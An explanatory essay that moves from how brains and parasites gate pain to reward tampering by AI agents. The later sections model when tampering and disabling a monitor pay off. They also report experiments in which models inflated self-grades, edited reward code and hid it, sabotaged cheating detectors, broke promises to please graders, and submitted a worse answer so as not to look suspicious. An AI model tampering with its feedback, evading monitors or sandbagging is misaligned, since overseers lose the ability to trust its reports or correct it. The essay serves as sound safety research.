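The system runs from the brain down to the spinal cord. The periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, receives input from areas involved in emotion, threat and planning. It acts through the lower brainstem and can reduce the pain signals sent up from the spinal cord. In 1969 David Reynolds stimulated this region in rats with an electrode and was able to operate on their abdomens without an anaesthetic. Allan Basbaum and Howard Fields described the pathway in a 1984 review that Vandam and Fink reprinted. The body's own opioids act at several points along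 the pathway, which is one reason morphine works.

This is a gate at the transmission stage of the feedback channel. It can also amplify pain, which would be useful after the danger has passed, when an injured animal needs to rest.

The best response to an injury depends heavily on the situation. For example, an animal attacked by a predator should struggle if the predator has hold of it, but stay still if the predator has immobilised it and moved away (Lefebvre, 2012). It might also benefit from crying out if relatives are near. Lefebvre suggests that the simplest way to produce such different behaviour is to raise or lower the threshold for pain. In 1985 L. S. Lester and Michael Fanselow found that exposure to a cat made rats less sensitive to pain, and that an opioid-blocking drug prevented this change. The rats did not need to decide to feel less pain, because exposure to the cat triggered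 the change.

### Soldiers and emergency patients

The best-known human evidence comes from Henry Beecher, an American doctor who questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers in Italy in 1943 and 1944. According to The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well*, three-quarters of them did not ask for pain relief even when he offered it. Points, a history site, reports that among men he questioned within 12 hours of their injury, 32% had no pain and 25% had only slight pain.

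In *Pain in men wounded in battle*, Beecher (1946) chose men with one of five kinds of severe wound, including compound fractures and penetrating wounds of the head, chest or abdomen. He left out anyone who was confused or in shock. He noticed that the men complained about a clumsy injection as much as anyone else would, so they had not lost the ability to feel pain.

Beecher thought the meaning of the wound mattered, because it got a soldier away from the fighting. But people can go without pain even when an injury brings them no such benefit. In 1982 Ronald Melzack, Patrick Wall and T. C. Ty published a study of 138 alert, coherent patients at an emergency clinic. *Latency of acute pain onset* (2005), a blog post that reprints the abstract, reports that 51 of them (37%) felt no pain when they were injured. Most of these patients began to feel pain within an hour, but some felt none for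 nine hours or more. The patients were mainly embarrassed at seeming careless or worried about losing wages, and none saw any way to gain from the injury.

Delayed pain was more common when only the skin was injured. Of 46 patients with skin injuries, such as cuts and burns, 53% had a period without pain. Of 86 with deeper injuries, such as fractures and sprains, 28% did. The difference might be a sensible feature of the gate, since walking on a broken ankle does more harm than walking with a cut arm. It might also reflect differences between the nerves in skin and in deeper tissue.

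Neither study shows how often the gate is useful. Blocking pain doesn't help a soldier on a stretcher, who has no need to run, and an office worker who feels nothing after a fall may keep walking on a fracture. The model allows for such errors, because a gate can be useful overall even if it occasionally blocks pain at the wrong time. The studies show that the brain can block severe pain completely under some conditions. The soldiers and patients did not choose those conditions, and there is no sign that they could have repeated the effect later.

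### Placebo, hypnosis and attention

Expectation can also reduce pain. Benedetti (2016), in *Beecher as Clinical Investigator*, credits Beecher with recognising that emotion can alter incoming pain signals and that placebos deserve serious study. Beecher (1955) cites an earlier study in which 120 of 199 people with headaches got relief from a placebo at some point. That figure exaggerates the effect, because many headaches go away on their own.

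In a 1978 experiment, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave placebos to patients recovering from dental surgery. When the patients whose pain had eased received naloxone, which blocks opioids, their pain increased. This suggests that the placebo had worked partly by releasing the body's own opioids. The patients had not decided to release them, and most placebo effects depend on a belief that people cannot adopt just because it would be useful.

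Belief may not always be essential, though. In 2016 Cláudia Carvalho and colleagues gave people with chronic back pain pills and told them the pills were placebos. After three weeks, pain had fallen by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.2 points in people who continued their usual treatment. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported improvement to please the researchers. If the effect is real, people can influence their pain by taking pills they know are placebos, but only modestly.

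Hypnosis comes closer to deliberate control. In 2019 Trevor Thompson and colleagues combined 85 experiments and found that direct suggestions of pain relief reduced pain by 42% in highly suggestible people and 29% in moderately suggestible ones, but helped the least suggestible people little. Hypnosis may also be able to act on one part of pain at a time. In an experiment Pierre Rainville and colleagues published in 1997, volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water, and suggestions about unpleasantness changed how much the pain bothered them but not how intense it felt.

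Nearly everyone can reduce their pain a little by concentrating on something else. In 2012 Christian Sprenger and colleagues applied heat to volunteers' arms during memory tasks. A harder task reduced both their pain and the response in the spinal cord, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, weakened this effect. A voluntary act can therefore reduce pain signals in the spinal cord. But severe pain is very hard to ignore, so distraction works least well against it.

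People can also arrange the conditions that trigger a gate. Gwern quotes Tomasik's example of people who become addicted to the endorphins released when they injure themselves. They cannot switch off pain directly, but they can trigger the gate through injury. A conditional gate is therefore safe from the agent only if the agent cannot easily produce the cue, or if the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the relief.

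"Cannot switch off pain" is accurate only in a limited sense. People can weaken their pain indirectly, and a minority can weaken it a great deal, but hardly anyone can silence any pain they choose, completely and for as long as they want.

### When parasites control the signal

Other organisms can exploit a mechanism that suppresses pain. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (Lozo, Aktipis and Alcock, 2025) reviews many bacteria, viruses and parasites that reduce their host's pain. Besides warning the brain, pain nerves detect microbes and release substances that attract immune cells, so a pathogen that suppresses these nerves may escape attack.

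Pathogens reduce their hosts' pain in very different ways. The leprosy bacterium invades the cells that support nerve fibres, and the fibres then degenerate. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reduces pain signals from the gut by activating opioid receptors, and naloxone reverses the effect. Herpes simplex virus 1 makes pain nerves less excitable by interfering with their sodium channels, which also lets the virus multiply faster.

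It is often unclear whether reducing pain is an adaptation of the pathogen or a side effect. The leprosy bacterium, for example, may benefit only from living in the nerves and gain nothing from the numbness. Lozo and colleagues also list bacteria with proteins resembling the enzymes that make morphine in poppies, but nobody knows whether these proteins affect pain. The evidence for adaptation is stronger in the blood-sucking bugs that spread Chagas disease. Their saliva contains substances that dull pain, and their plant-feeding relatives lack them, as one would expect if the substances evolved to stop animals from noticing the bite.

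Some pathogens benefit from causing pain. *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which can cause flesh-eating infections, activates pain nerves and makes them release a substance that suppresses the immune response to the bacterium. The Guinea worm causes a burning pain as it emerges from the skin. Patients often put the leg in cold water for relief, and the worm then releases its larvae, which need to reach water. The pain accurately signals damage to the leg, but the patient's response helps the worm.

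Parasites can also interfere further along, in the systems that choose what an animal does. Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel (2018), in *Mind Control*, describe the jewel wasp, which stings a cockroach in the brain and feeds it alive to its young. The venom suppresses the cockroach's drive to leave, so the wasp does not need to paralyse it. The cockroach can still groom, fly and right itself, but it rarely starts walking.

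In *Invisible Designers* (2019), the psychologist Marco Del Giudice proposes that such attacks have shaped the brain itself. He groups the possible defences into four kinds:

- Restricting access to the brain, as the barrier between the blood and the brain does.
- Making manipulation expensive, for instance by requiring a parasite to produce large amounts of a signalling chemical.
- Making signals complex, so that a parasite has to reproduce the right timing or combination of chemicals.
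- Making control systems robust, so that they keep working when a parasite disrupts one part.

If Del Giudice is right, a simple switch for pain would also have made animals vulnerable to parasites, because any parasite that could produce the chemical that operated the switch could turn off its host's pain. A pain system spread over many regions and chemicals would be harder for a parasite to manipulate, but also harder for the animal to control voluntarily. Animals might therefore lack a switch partly as a side effect of defences against other organisms, even if they would have used one well.

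The hypothesis is difficult to test because the same features have other uses. Backup pathways help after a head injury, and complex signals can carry more information. The barrier around the brain also keeps out ordinary toxins. A comparison of related species would provide stronger evidence if it showed that species with a longer history of manipulative parasites have better-protected signals in the systems those parasites attack.

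## Reward tampering and interference with monitors: definitions and incentives

Unlike an animal, a coding agent may be able to edit the files that carry its feedback. The fourth step of the argument from pain to AI oversight is that an agent with such access would misuse it. How plausible this is depends on what the agent would gain by interfering and whether trained systems pursue reward at all.

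### Five kinds of interference

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. One form is reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in what the reward measures but leaves the measuring process intact. Another is reward tampering, in which the agent changes the process that computes the reward or corrupts the information that process receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a number, from tampering with the function's inputs.

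An agent can also influence the people who give feedback, or interfere with a monitor. A monitor is a person or program that watches the agent and can report, block or correct it. The table gives an example of each for a single coding agent.

| Kind of interference | What the coding agent does | Stage of the feedback channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Writes a program that returns the right answers for the inputs in the tests and fails on all others | None altered; the sensor stage already had a gap |
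| Tampering with the reward function | Edits the scoring program so that it outputs 1 whatever the results | Evaluation |
| Tampering with the inputs | Overwrites the results file to record failed checks as passes | Transmission |
| Influencing the people who give feedback | Writes a misleading summary, so that a reviewer rates a broken feature as finished | Evaluation |
| Interfering with a monitor | Shuts down the logging that a separate monitoring program reads | Transmission in the monitor's own channel; the reward may not change |

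Different exploits need different protections. Making the results file read-only stops the agent from overwriting it but doesn't stop the agent from using memorised answers. Preventing that requires better tests.

Researchers use the terms "tampering" and "gaming" slightly differently. Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the reward function works as written but receives false information. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats tampering as the most studied form of reward hacking and notes that some frameworks include gaming as well.

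Whether an action counts as tampering also depends on what the designers assumed. Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to conditions that the designers assume will hold, such as the agent leaving the scoring program alone. Rewriting a faulty test is tampering if the designers assumed the agent would not touch the tests, but not if its instructions include maintaining them. Nobody could tell which case applies from a record of the agent's actions and rewards alone.

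Influence on people is the hardest kind to define, since a clear and accurate summary also changes a reviewer's rating. A reasonable test is whether the summary makes the rating a better or worse guide to the work. Misleading a reviewer may also have longer-lasting effects than falsifying a file, because engineers often train the reward function on people's ratings, so one misled reviewer can affect how the system scores later attempts. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by influencing users' emotions so that they click "like" more often.

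An agent with access to the training software could attack the update stage too, for example by making the software discard low scores.

### How to read an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision, and researchers use it to check which things an agent has a reason to influence. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it tries to maximise, such as reward, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one node can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, because each time step has its own copy of every node.

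Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as something the agent can bring about and that would increase the reward it observes. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions through X to the reward. The coding agent's diagram might contain these two paths:

write code → program works → tests pass → reward

edit scoring program → reward

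The designers want the agent to earn reward by writing code, but the diagram shows that it can also earn reward by editing the scoring program. If the scoring program runs on a machine that the agent cannot reach, the diagram no longer has an arrow from the agent's decision to the scoring program, and the agent no longer has an incentive to edit that program.

When X affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing X only by making it more informative. For example, a coding agent might make its program print intermediate values, which do not affect the reward directly but help the agent choose its next edit.

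A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the scoring program already outputs 1 for everything, the agent gains nothing by editing it, even though the diagram includes an arrow for that effect.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

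Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is a setting that can be +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and not rocks, so the right settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with the wrong settings, which reward it for rocks instead. If it walks over a tile that represents the user, both settings become correct. But each setting also has a tile of its own, and standing on that tile flips the setting.

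An agent that maximises its observed reward will change both settings to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step. Under the correct settings, the same arrangement would score 0 and a diamond alone would score 1. The incentive comes from a path that runs from the agent's action to the setting to the reward and bypasses the positions of the rocks and diamonds.

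An agent can also tamper by avoiding correction. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that judges its plans by its current settings and predicts that new settings would change its later behavior. It avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks, which it would stop doing if corrected.

In another version of the grid, the reward depends on what the agent sees, which is only four nearby squares. Visiting a particular tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

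The agent has a reason not to tape over the lens if it needs to see where it is going. That reason disappears if the reward function gets its information from a separate source. A coding agent can read its test results and then falsify the copy sent to the scoring program without losing any information, unlike a person who numbs an injured foot and loses information they need.

### When tampering beats honest work

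Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering is always the better choice for a reward-maximising agent under the following conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can tamper in every situation, and tampering earns an average reward of 1. Honest work earns an average of at most r per step, where r is less than 1.

The agent may care less about later rewards than about immediate ones. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by βᵗ, where the discount factor β is at least 0 but less than 1. Only the next reward counts if β is 0, while distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones if β is close to 1.

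An agent that tampers at every step gets a total of

1 + β + β² + … = 1 / (1 − β)

No other course of action can earn more, because 1 is the highest possible reward. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best, it gets at most r for that step and β / (1 − β) afterwards. The advantage of tampering immediately is therefore at least

1 / (1 − β) − r − β / (1 − β) = 1 − r

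This is greater than 0 for any discount factor. If r is 0.8 and β is 0.9, tampering is worth 10, and one honest step followed by tampering is worth at most 9.8. Always working honestly is worth at most 8.

An agent that cares only about its next reward would have no reason to make long-term plans, but it would still have this incentive, because the gap remains 1 − r when β is 0.

The conditions are easiest to meet when a language model grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. The model can then give itself a grade of 1 whatever it wrote. Africa and Ting found that two small models learned to do roughly this.

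### Tampering that is costly, uncertain or detected

Most real tampering takes effort, may fail and may get the agent caught. The table shows when tampering would still be worthwhile for an agent that can get a reward of 0.8 per step honestly, and for one that can get only 0.1. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away is worth about half as much as an immediate one. Only detection affects the agent's later opportunities.

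| Complication | Tampering pays if | When r = 0.8 | When r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt costs c | c < 1 − r | c is below 0.2 | c is below 0.9 |
| Each attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise earns 0 | q > r | q is above 80% | q is above 10% |
| The agent must first spend k steps earning nothing | βᵏ > r | k is at most 22 | k is at most 229 |
| Each attempt has a probability d of detection, which ends all reward at once | d < 1 − r / (1 − β + βr) | d is below 0.25% | d is below 8.3% |

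In every row, tampering is more attractive when honest work earns little reward. This suggests that agents have the strongest incentive to tamper on the tasks they are worst at. An agent that can pass every test honestly gains nothing from tampering, because r is then 1 and the gap disappears.

The last row comes from comparing two expected totals, which are (1 − d) / (1 − β(1 − d)) for an agent that tampers until it is caught and r / (1 − β) for an honest one. If β is 0.99, r is 0.8 and each attempt has a 1% chance of detection, these are about 50 and 80, so the agent should work honestly.

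A small risk of detection can therefore deter an agent that looks far ahead and does well honestly, but it has much less effect on a short-sighted agent. If the same agent had a discount factor of 0, the risk would have to be above 20% to deter it. The original result, unlike the effect of punishment, does not depend on how far ahead the agent looks.

Deterrence also gives the agent a reason to attack the monitor. In the example above, honest work is worth 80 and undetected tampering is worth 100. If the agent could disable the monitor without anyone noticing, it would gain up to 20 by doing so and then tampering.

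Africa and Ting's proof also assumes that the agent can tamper in every situation. If a lapse in file permissions makes tampering possible only occasionally, the proof fails, because tampering might leave the agent in a worse position to do honest work later. The agent might still tamper when it can, and might even look for opportunities to do so.

These results describe what would be best for an agent that maximises observed reward. They do not show that training produces such an agent.

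### Whether trained systems would want reward

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would have an incentive to control its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

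An agent that plans well can easily test whether its reward depends only on the camera's view by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, its best plan is to control the camera and prevent anyone from interfering.

A coding agent faces the same ambiguity. In training, the results file has nearly always recorded a pass when the program worked and not otherwise, but a single edit could make the file record a pass for a program that doesn't work. The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at working out where its reward comes from, that it recognises the value of experiments like this edit, and that nothing in its design strongly favours the harmless explanation. Cohen and colleagues accept that such assumptions are open to dispute.

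In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether training makes reward the goal. Training strengthens whatever computations led to a high score. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that collects rubbish. The robot might learn, for example, to grab anything near the centre of its view that looks like rubbish. Training can strengthen this pattern without reward being part of it.

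On this view, a coding agent might learn to read error messages and fix the bugs behind them. If it never tried editing the results file during training, no update would have strengthened that behaviour. It might even deliberately avoid tampering. If it cared about working code, it could foresee that being rewarded for false results would train it to care less about the code, much as a person might refuse a drug because they expect to become addicted.

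Turner's argument does not imply that trained agents are safe. An agent that happens to tamper during training and scores highly for it will learn tampering like any other habit. Habits that worked well in training can also lead to bad behaviour in new situations. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues call this failure misgeneralisation and distinguish it from reward hacking.

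The two views make different predictions:

| Situation | If reward becomes the goal | If reward only shapes habits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that never tampered in training finds an unprotected results file | It tampers once it understands that this would raise its reward | It usually goes on fixing bugs |
| A few attempts in training tamper by accident and score highly | This matters little, because the agent would have worked it out anyway | Tampering becomes a habit |
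| The agent gets better at planning | It tampers more | It gets better at what it already does, and may deliberately avoid tampering |

The two sides disagree partly because they describe different kinds of system. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that models where its reward comes from and plans to maximize it. Turner describes a network that training adjusts from outside. Current language-model agents have features of both, since training adjusts them from outside but they can also reason about how someone will score their work. How far Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to these agents therefore depends largely on whether training strengthens that reasoning.

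### When training favours reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader could be a scoring program, an evaluation or a monitor. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. For example, a model might reward hack by habitually skipping difficult tests, without thinking about how anyone will score it.

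Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes the opposite case, in which a model could pass the tests by hard-coding the answers but reasons that a grader would probably notice. It writes the program properly, so it is seeking reward without hacking it. The risk is that it will behave differently when it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while users or developers wanted the opposite. Later versions sided with the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce reward-seeking only under some conditions.

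Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for working out those conditions by measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

This resembles natural selection. Suppose that a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.5. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves thinking about the grader becomes

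(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 15%

after one round of training.

A trait can also spread during training without itself increasing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that accompanied bad actions became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any action could not spread. This supports Turner's point that training cannot directly strengthen tampering that the agent never tries.

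An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explain why variety might favour reward-seeking. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

pR + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking, R is the average reward when it does, and L is the average when it does not. L depends on local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment but may be useless elsewhere. Training increases p as long as R is greater than L, but it also increases L. If L catches up with R early enough, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage and stays rare.

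Early in training, local skill is reinforced much more strongly than reward-seeking because p is very small. In this model, the push toward reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L), and the push toward local skill is proportional to (1 − p)L(1 − L). If p is 0.001, R is 0.7 and L is 0.4, these expressions equal about 0.0003 and 0.24. If both are equally easy to learn, the push toward local skill is about 800 times as strong.

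Now suppose the model trains in 1,000 such environments, and that reward-seeking carries over fully from each to all the others while local skills do not carry over. The pushes towards reward-seeking add up to about 0.3, while each local skill still gets only 0.24, so the variety of environments has made the two roughly equal. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took for reward-seeking to overtake the local skills.

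The toy model leaves out the extra effort of reasoning about the grader and treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. It also assumes that reward-seeking carries over well between tasks. A reader of the post pointed out that harmless general skills such as arithmetic carry over too. Varied training might therefore improve honest work enough to close the gap with reward-seeking.

If the framework is right, Turner's account fits narrow training best, because local habits can prevail before reward-seeking becomes common. Broad training makes the outcome Cohen and colleagues predict more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to take reward-seeking seriously: it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary reasoning about how to serve some other aim. Even so, a reward-seeking agent will tamper only if it can and expects to gain by it.

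### Why an agent might disable a monitor

An agent with no interest in reward may still have a reason to interfere with a monitor. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's power to stop an agent lowers its expected success at almost any goal. A coding agent that wants only to finish its program is less likely to finish if a monitor can halt it.

The argument applies to an agent that treats its goal as settled, sees no benefit in correction, and has a goal that does not depend on the welfare of the people who can stop it. A goal of protecting people in general is only a partial safeguard, because the agent could weaken oversight without hurting anyone, for example by giving its reviewer so many logs that the reviewer gives up.

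Clark notes that the incentive can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its goal or thinks that oversight will correct its mistakes. Suppose that an unjustified stop loses the agent 10 units of whatever it values, and a justified one saves it 30 units by preventing a mistake. The agent breaks even when one stop in four is justified. If half are justified, the average stop gains it 10 units (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10), so it should want to keep the monitor. If only one in five is justified, the average stop loses it 2 units (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10), and it would be better off without the monitor.

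An overconfident agent underestimates how often it is wrong, so it may disable a monitor it would have been better off keeping. An animal with poor judgement would misuse a pain switch in much the same way. But the agent considers being stopped justified only if it helps the agent's own goal. If that goal conflicts with what people want, a monitor that protects people will get in the agent's way, and better judgement will not give the agent a reason to keep it.

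## What AI systems have done when they could reach their own feedback

According to the fourth step of the argument, AI systems will misuse any access they have to their own feedback. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers deliberately created the opportunity. Other agents have interfered with their evaluations when nobody was testing for this, and in July 2026 hundreds of them attacked another company's computers while doing so.

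### A button that relieves simulated needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to a pain switch. Simulated agents on a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Each agent had three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need grew at every step and fell when the agent did that activity. The agent earned one reward for reaching the goal and another whenever its needs fell. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero and did nothing else.

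Metoyer counted a training run as successful if the agent was reaching the goal in at least 90% of its attempts by the end. 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset, and 2 of 80 succeeded with it. On another task, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none of 20 with it.

The obvious explanation is that pressing the button paid better than doing the task, but this is wrong. The agent's total need, or drive, is the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward for relief at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Over an attempt of T steps, everything between the first and last values cancels:

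(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The final drive cannot be below zero, so relief can be worth at most 0.75 in total, however often the agent presses. Pressing at the first step earns all of it. Later presses only recover what the agent lost as its needs grew again.

Reaching the goal after t steps earns a further 1 − 0.9t/640. If the needs grow slowly, an agent that presses once and then takes a typical 17-step route to the goal earns about 1.7 in total. An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and always found a route to the goal worth more than 0.75. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering beats honest work does not apply here, because it assumes that tampering earns the maximum reward at every step. The best plan in Metoyer's grid was to press once or twice and still do the task.

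The agents did not behave much like rats at a lever either. They had seven actions, so an agent choosing at random would press on 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the agents typically pressed on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the version of the training algorithm. When needs grew quickly, they pressed on 27% or 19%. Otherwise their behaviour stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only about 15% of attempts and mostly wandered until time ran out.

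Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the button made random behaviour too comfortable. An agent acting at random would press it about 91 times in a full-length attempt, which would keep its needs low and collect most of the available relief. The occasional reward for reaching the goal might then have had little effect among so many small rewards for relief. The records are consistent with this explanation. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs. It later failed in 77 of those, and had even partly learned the task beforehand in only 7 of the 77.

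Metoyer's agents failed differently from Brand's patients, who already knew how to use a screwdriver and switched off the shock to finish a job. The agents never learned their task, because the button removed much of their reason to learn it.

The need signal helped when the agents could not reset it. On the key-and-door task, with slowly growing needs and the better training algorithm, all 20 runs succeeded when the agents had the signal but no reset button. Without the signal, 11 of 20 runs succeeded, and with both the signal and the button, 1 of 20 did. A feedback signal that an agent can silence may therefore be worse than no signal.

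Charging the agent for each press solved the problem if the charge was large enough.

| Cost per press | Successful runs | Median presses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 27 presses add up to 0.27, which is less than the relief available. With a penalty of 0.1, they would add up to 2.7, far more than relief could ever be worth. Metoyer had expected only about 3 of 20 runs to succeed at the higher penalty. The penalty works much like a shock that Brand's patients could not disconnect. It also requires the designer to detect every press, because an agent that could hide its presses would avoid the penalty.

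The result may depend on details of the training. Metoyer used one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout, and a setting that encouraged less random behaviour might have prevented the result. The button was also always available, while a coding agent's results file rarely is. Still, the experiment weakens the reassuring idea that an agent will leave its feedback alone if tampering earns less reward than honest work. That is true of an agent that has already found the best plan, but an agent in training is still looking for it.

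### Language models that grade their own work

In Metoyer's grid, relief was worth at most a fixed amount, but Africa and Ting tested a case where tampering could always earn the maximum reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version of the training, each model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but an outside score determined the reward. In a third, an outside score determined the reward and the model did not grade itself.

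When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside score instead, accuracy was about 0.20. Accuracy here measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even a good summary scores well below 1, so comparing the two scores is more informative than looking at the 0.05 alone. Once a model gives every summary nearly full marks, its reward no longer depends on their quality, so training cannot improve the summaries.

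Separating the grade from the reward helped more on some tasks than others. On summaries, the gap between the model's grade and its accuracy fell from about 0.92 to 0.55. On arithmetic and film reviews, it fell to around zero or below. The models seem to have been overconfident about their summaries even when they gained nothing by it, so removing the incentive to inflate grades was not enough to make the grades accurate.

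Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. This may be partly because those answers are easy to check, but a model that is usually right also has little room to inflate its grade. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while overstating its grades, so an agent can do useful work and corrupt its feedback at the same time.

Tampering was unusually easy for these models because they only had to write a high number and nobody checked it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach models to tamper this way within 500 rounds. It provides little evidence about tampering that takes several steps or that somebody might notice.

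### When cheating spreads

Tampering was harder in an earlier experiment. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that the model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and tried to hide it in seven of them. A model that had not been trained to cheat never tampered in 100,000 trials.

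The model tampered very rarely, even though the researchers had built the tasks to encourage it. But it had never been trained to edit its own reward, so it seems to have extended what it learned from milder cheating. This fits Turner's account that training strengthens habits, if a habit can be as general as "do whatever gets a high score".

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes a model trained on coding tasks where it could earn full marks by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. In one test, researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating. Ozer and colleagues note that it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.

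This is more worrying for oversight than the original cheating, because an agent that had learned to exploit its reward went on to weaken a monitor. The 12% figure is not an estimate for ordinary models, because the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and told the model about ways to cheat. They also found that the misbehaviour spread much less if the training instructions said cheating was acceptable. Apparently, the model's learning depended on whether it was breaking a rule as well as on what earned reward.

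### Models that follow the grader

An agent that cares about its grader's approval has a reason to tamper with its feedback, even if it has never done so. Højmark and colleagues tested whether wanting this approval affected honesty in early and late versions of o3. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

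Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, although it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour differed by 78 percentage points depending on what it thought the grader wanted, compared with 16 points for the early version. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to. Its behaviour changed more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which led it to keep the promise it had usually broken.

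To check whether the late version had just absorbed the documents better, the researchers also tested conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, on harmless questions of programming style. The model's preferences between those parties changed much less during training, while its tendency to follow the grader grew. The researchers found a similar effect in two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

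The o3 versions had received no safety training and are not the model that OpenAI released. The evidence that the grader's influence on the model grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. In the promise test, the model could please the grader but not alter it, so the test measured a motive rather than tampering. In tests meant to draw out reward-seeking, though, both the early and the late version looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts.

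Højmark and colleagues also repeat an example Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that flagged only implausibly good scores would have missed this.

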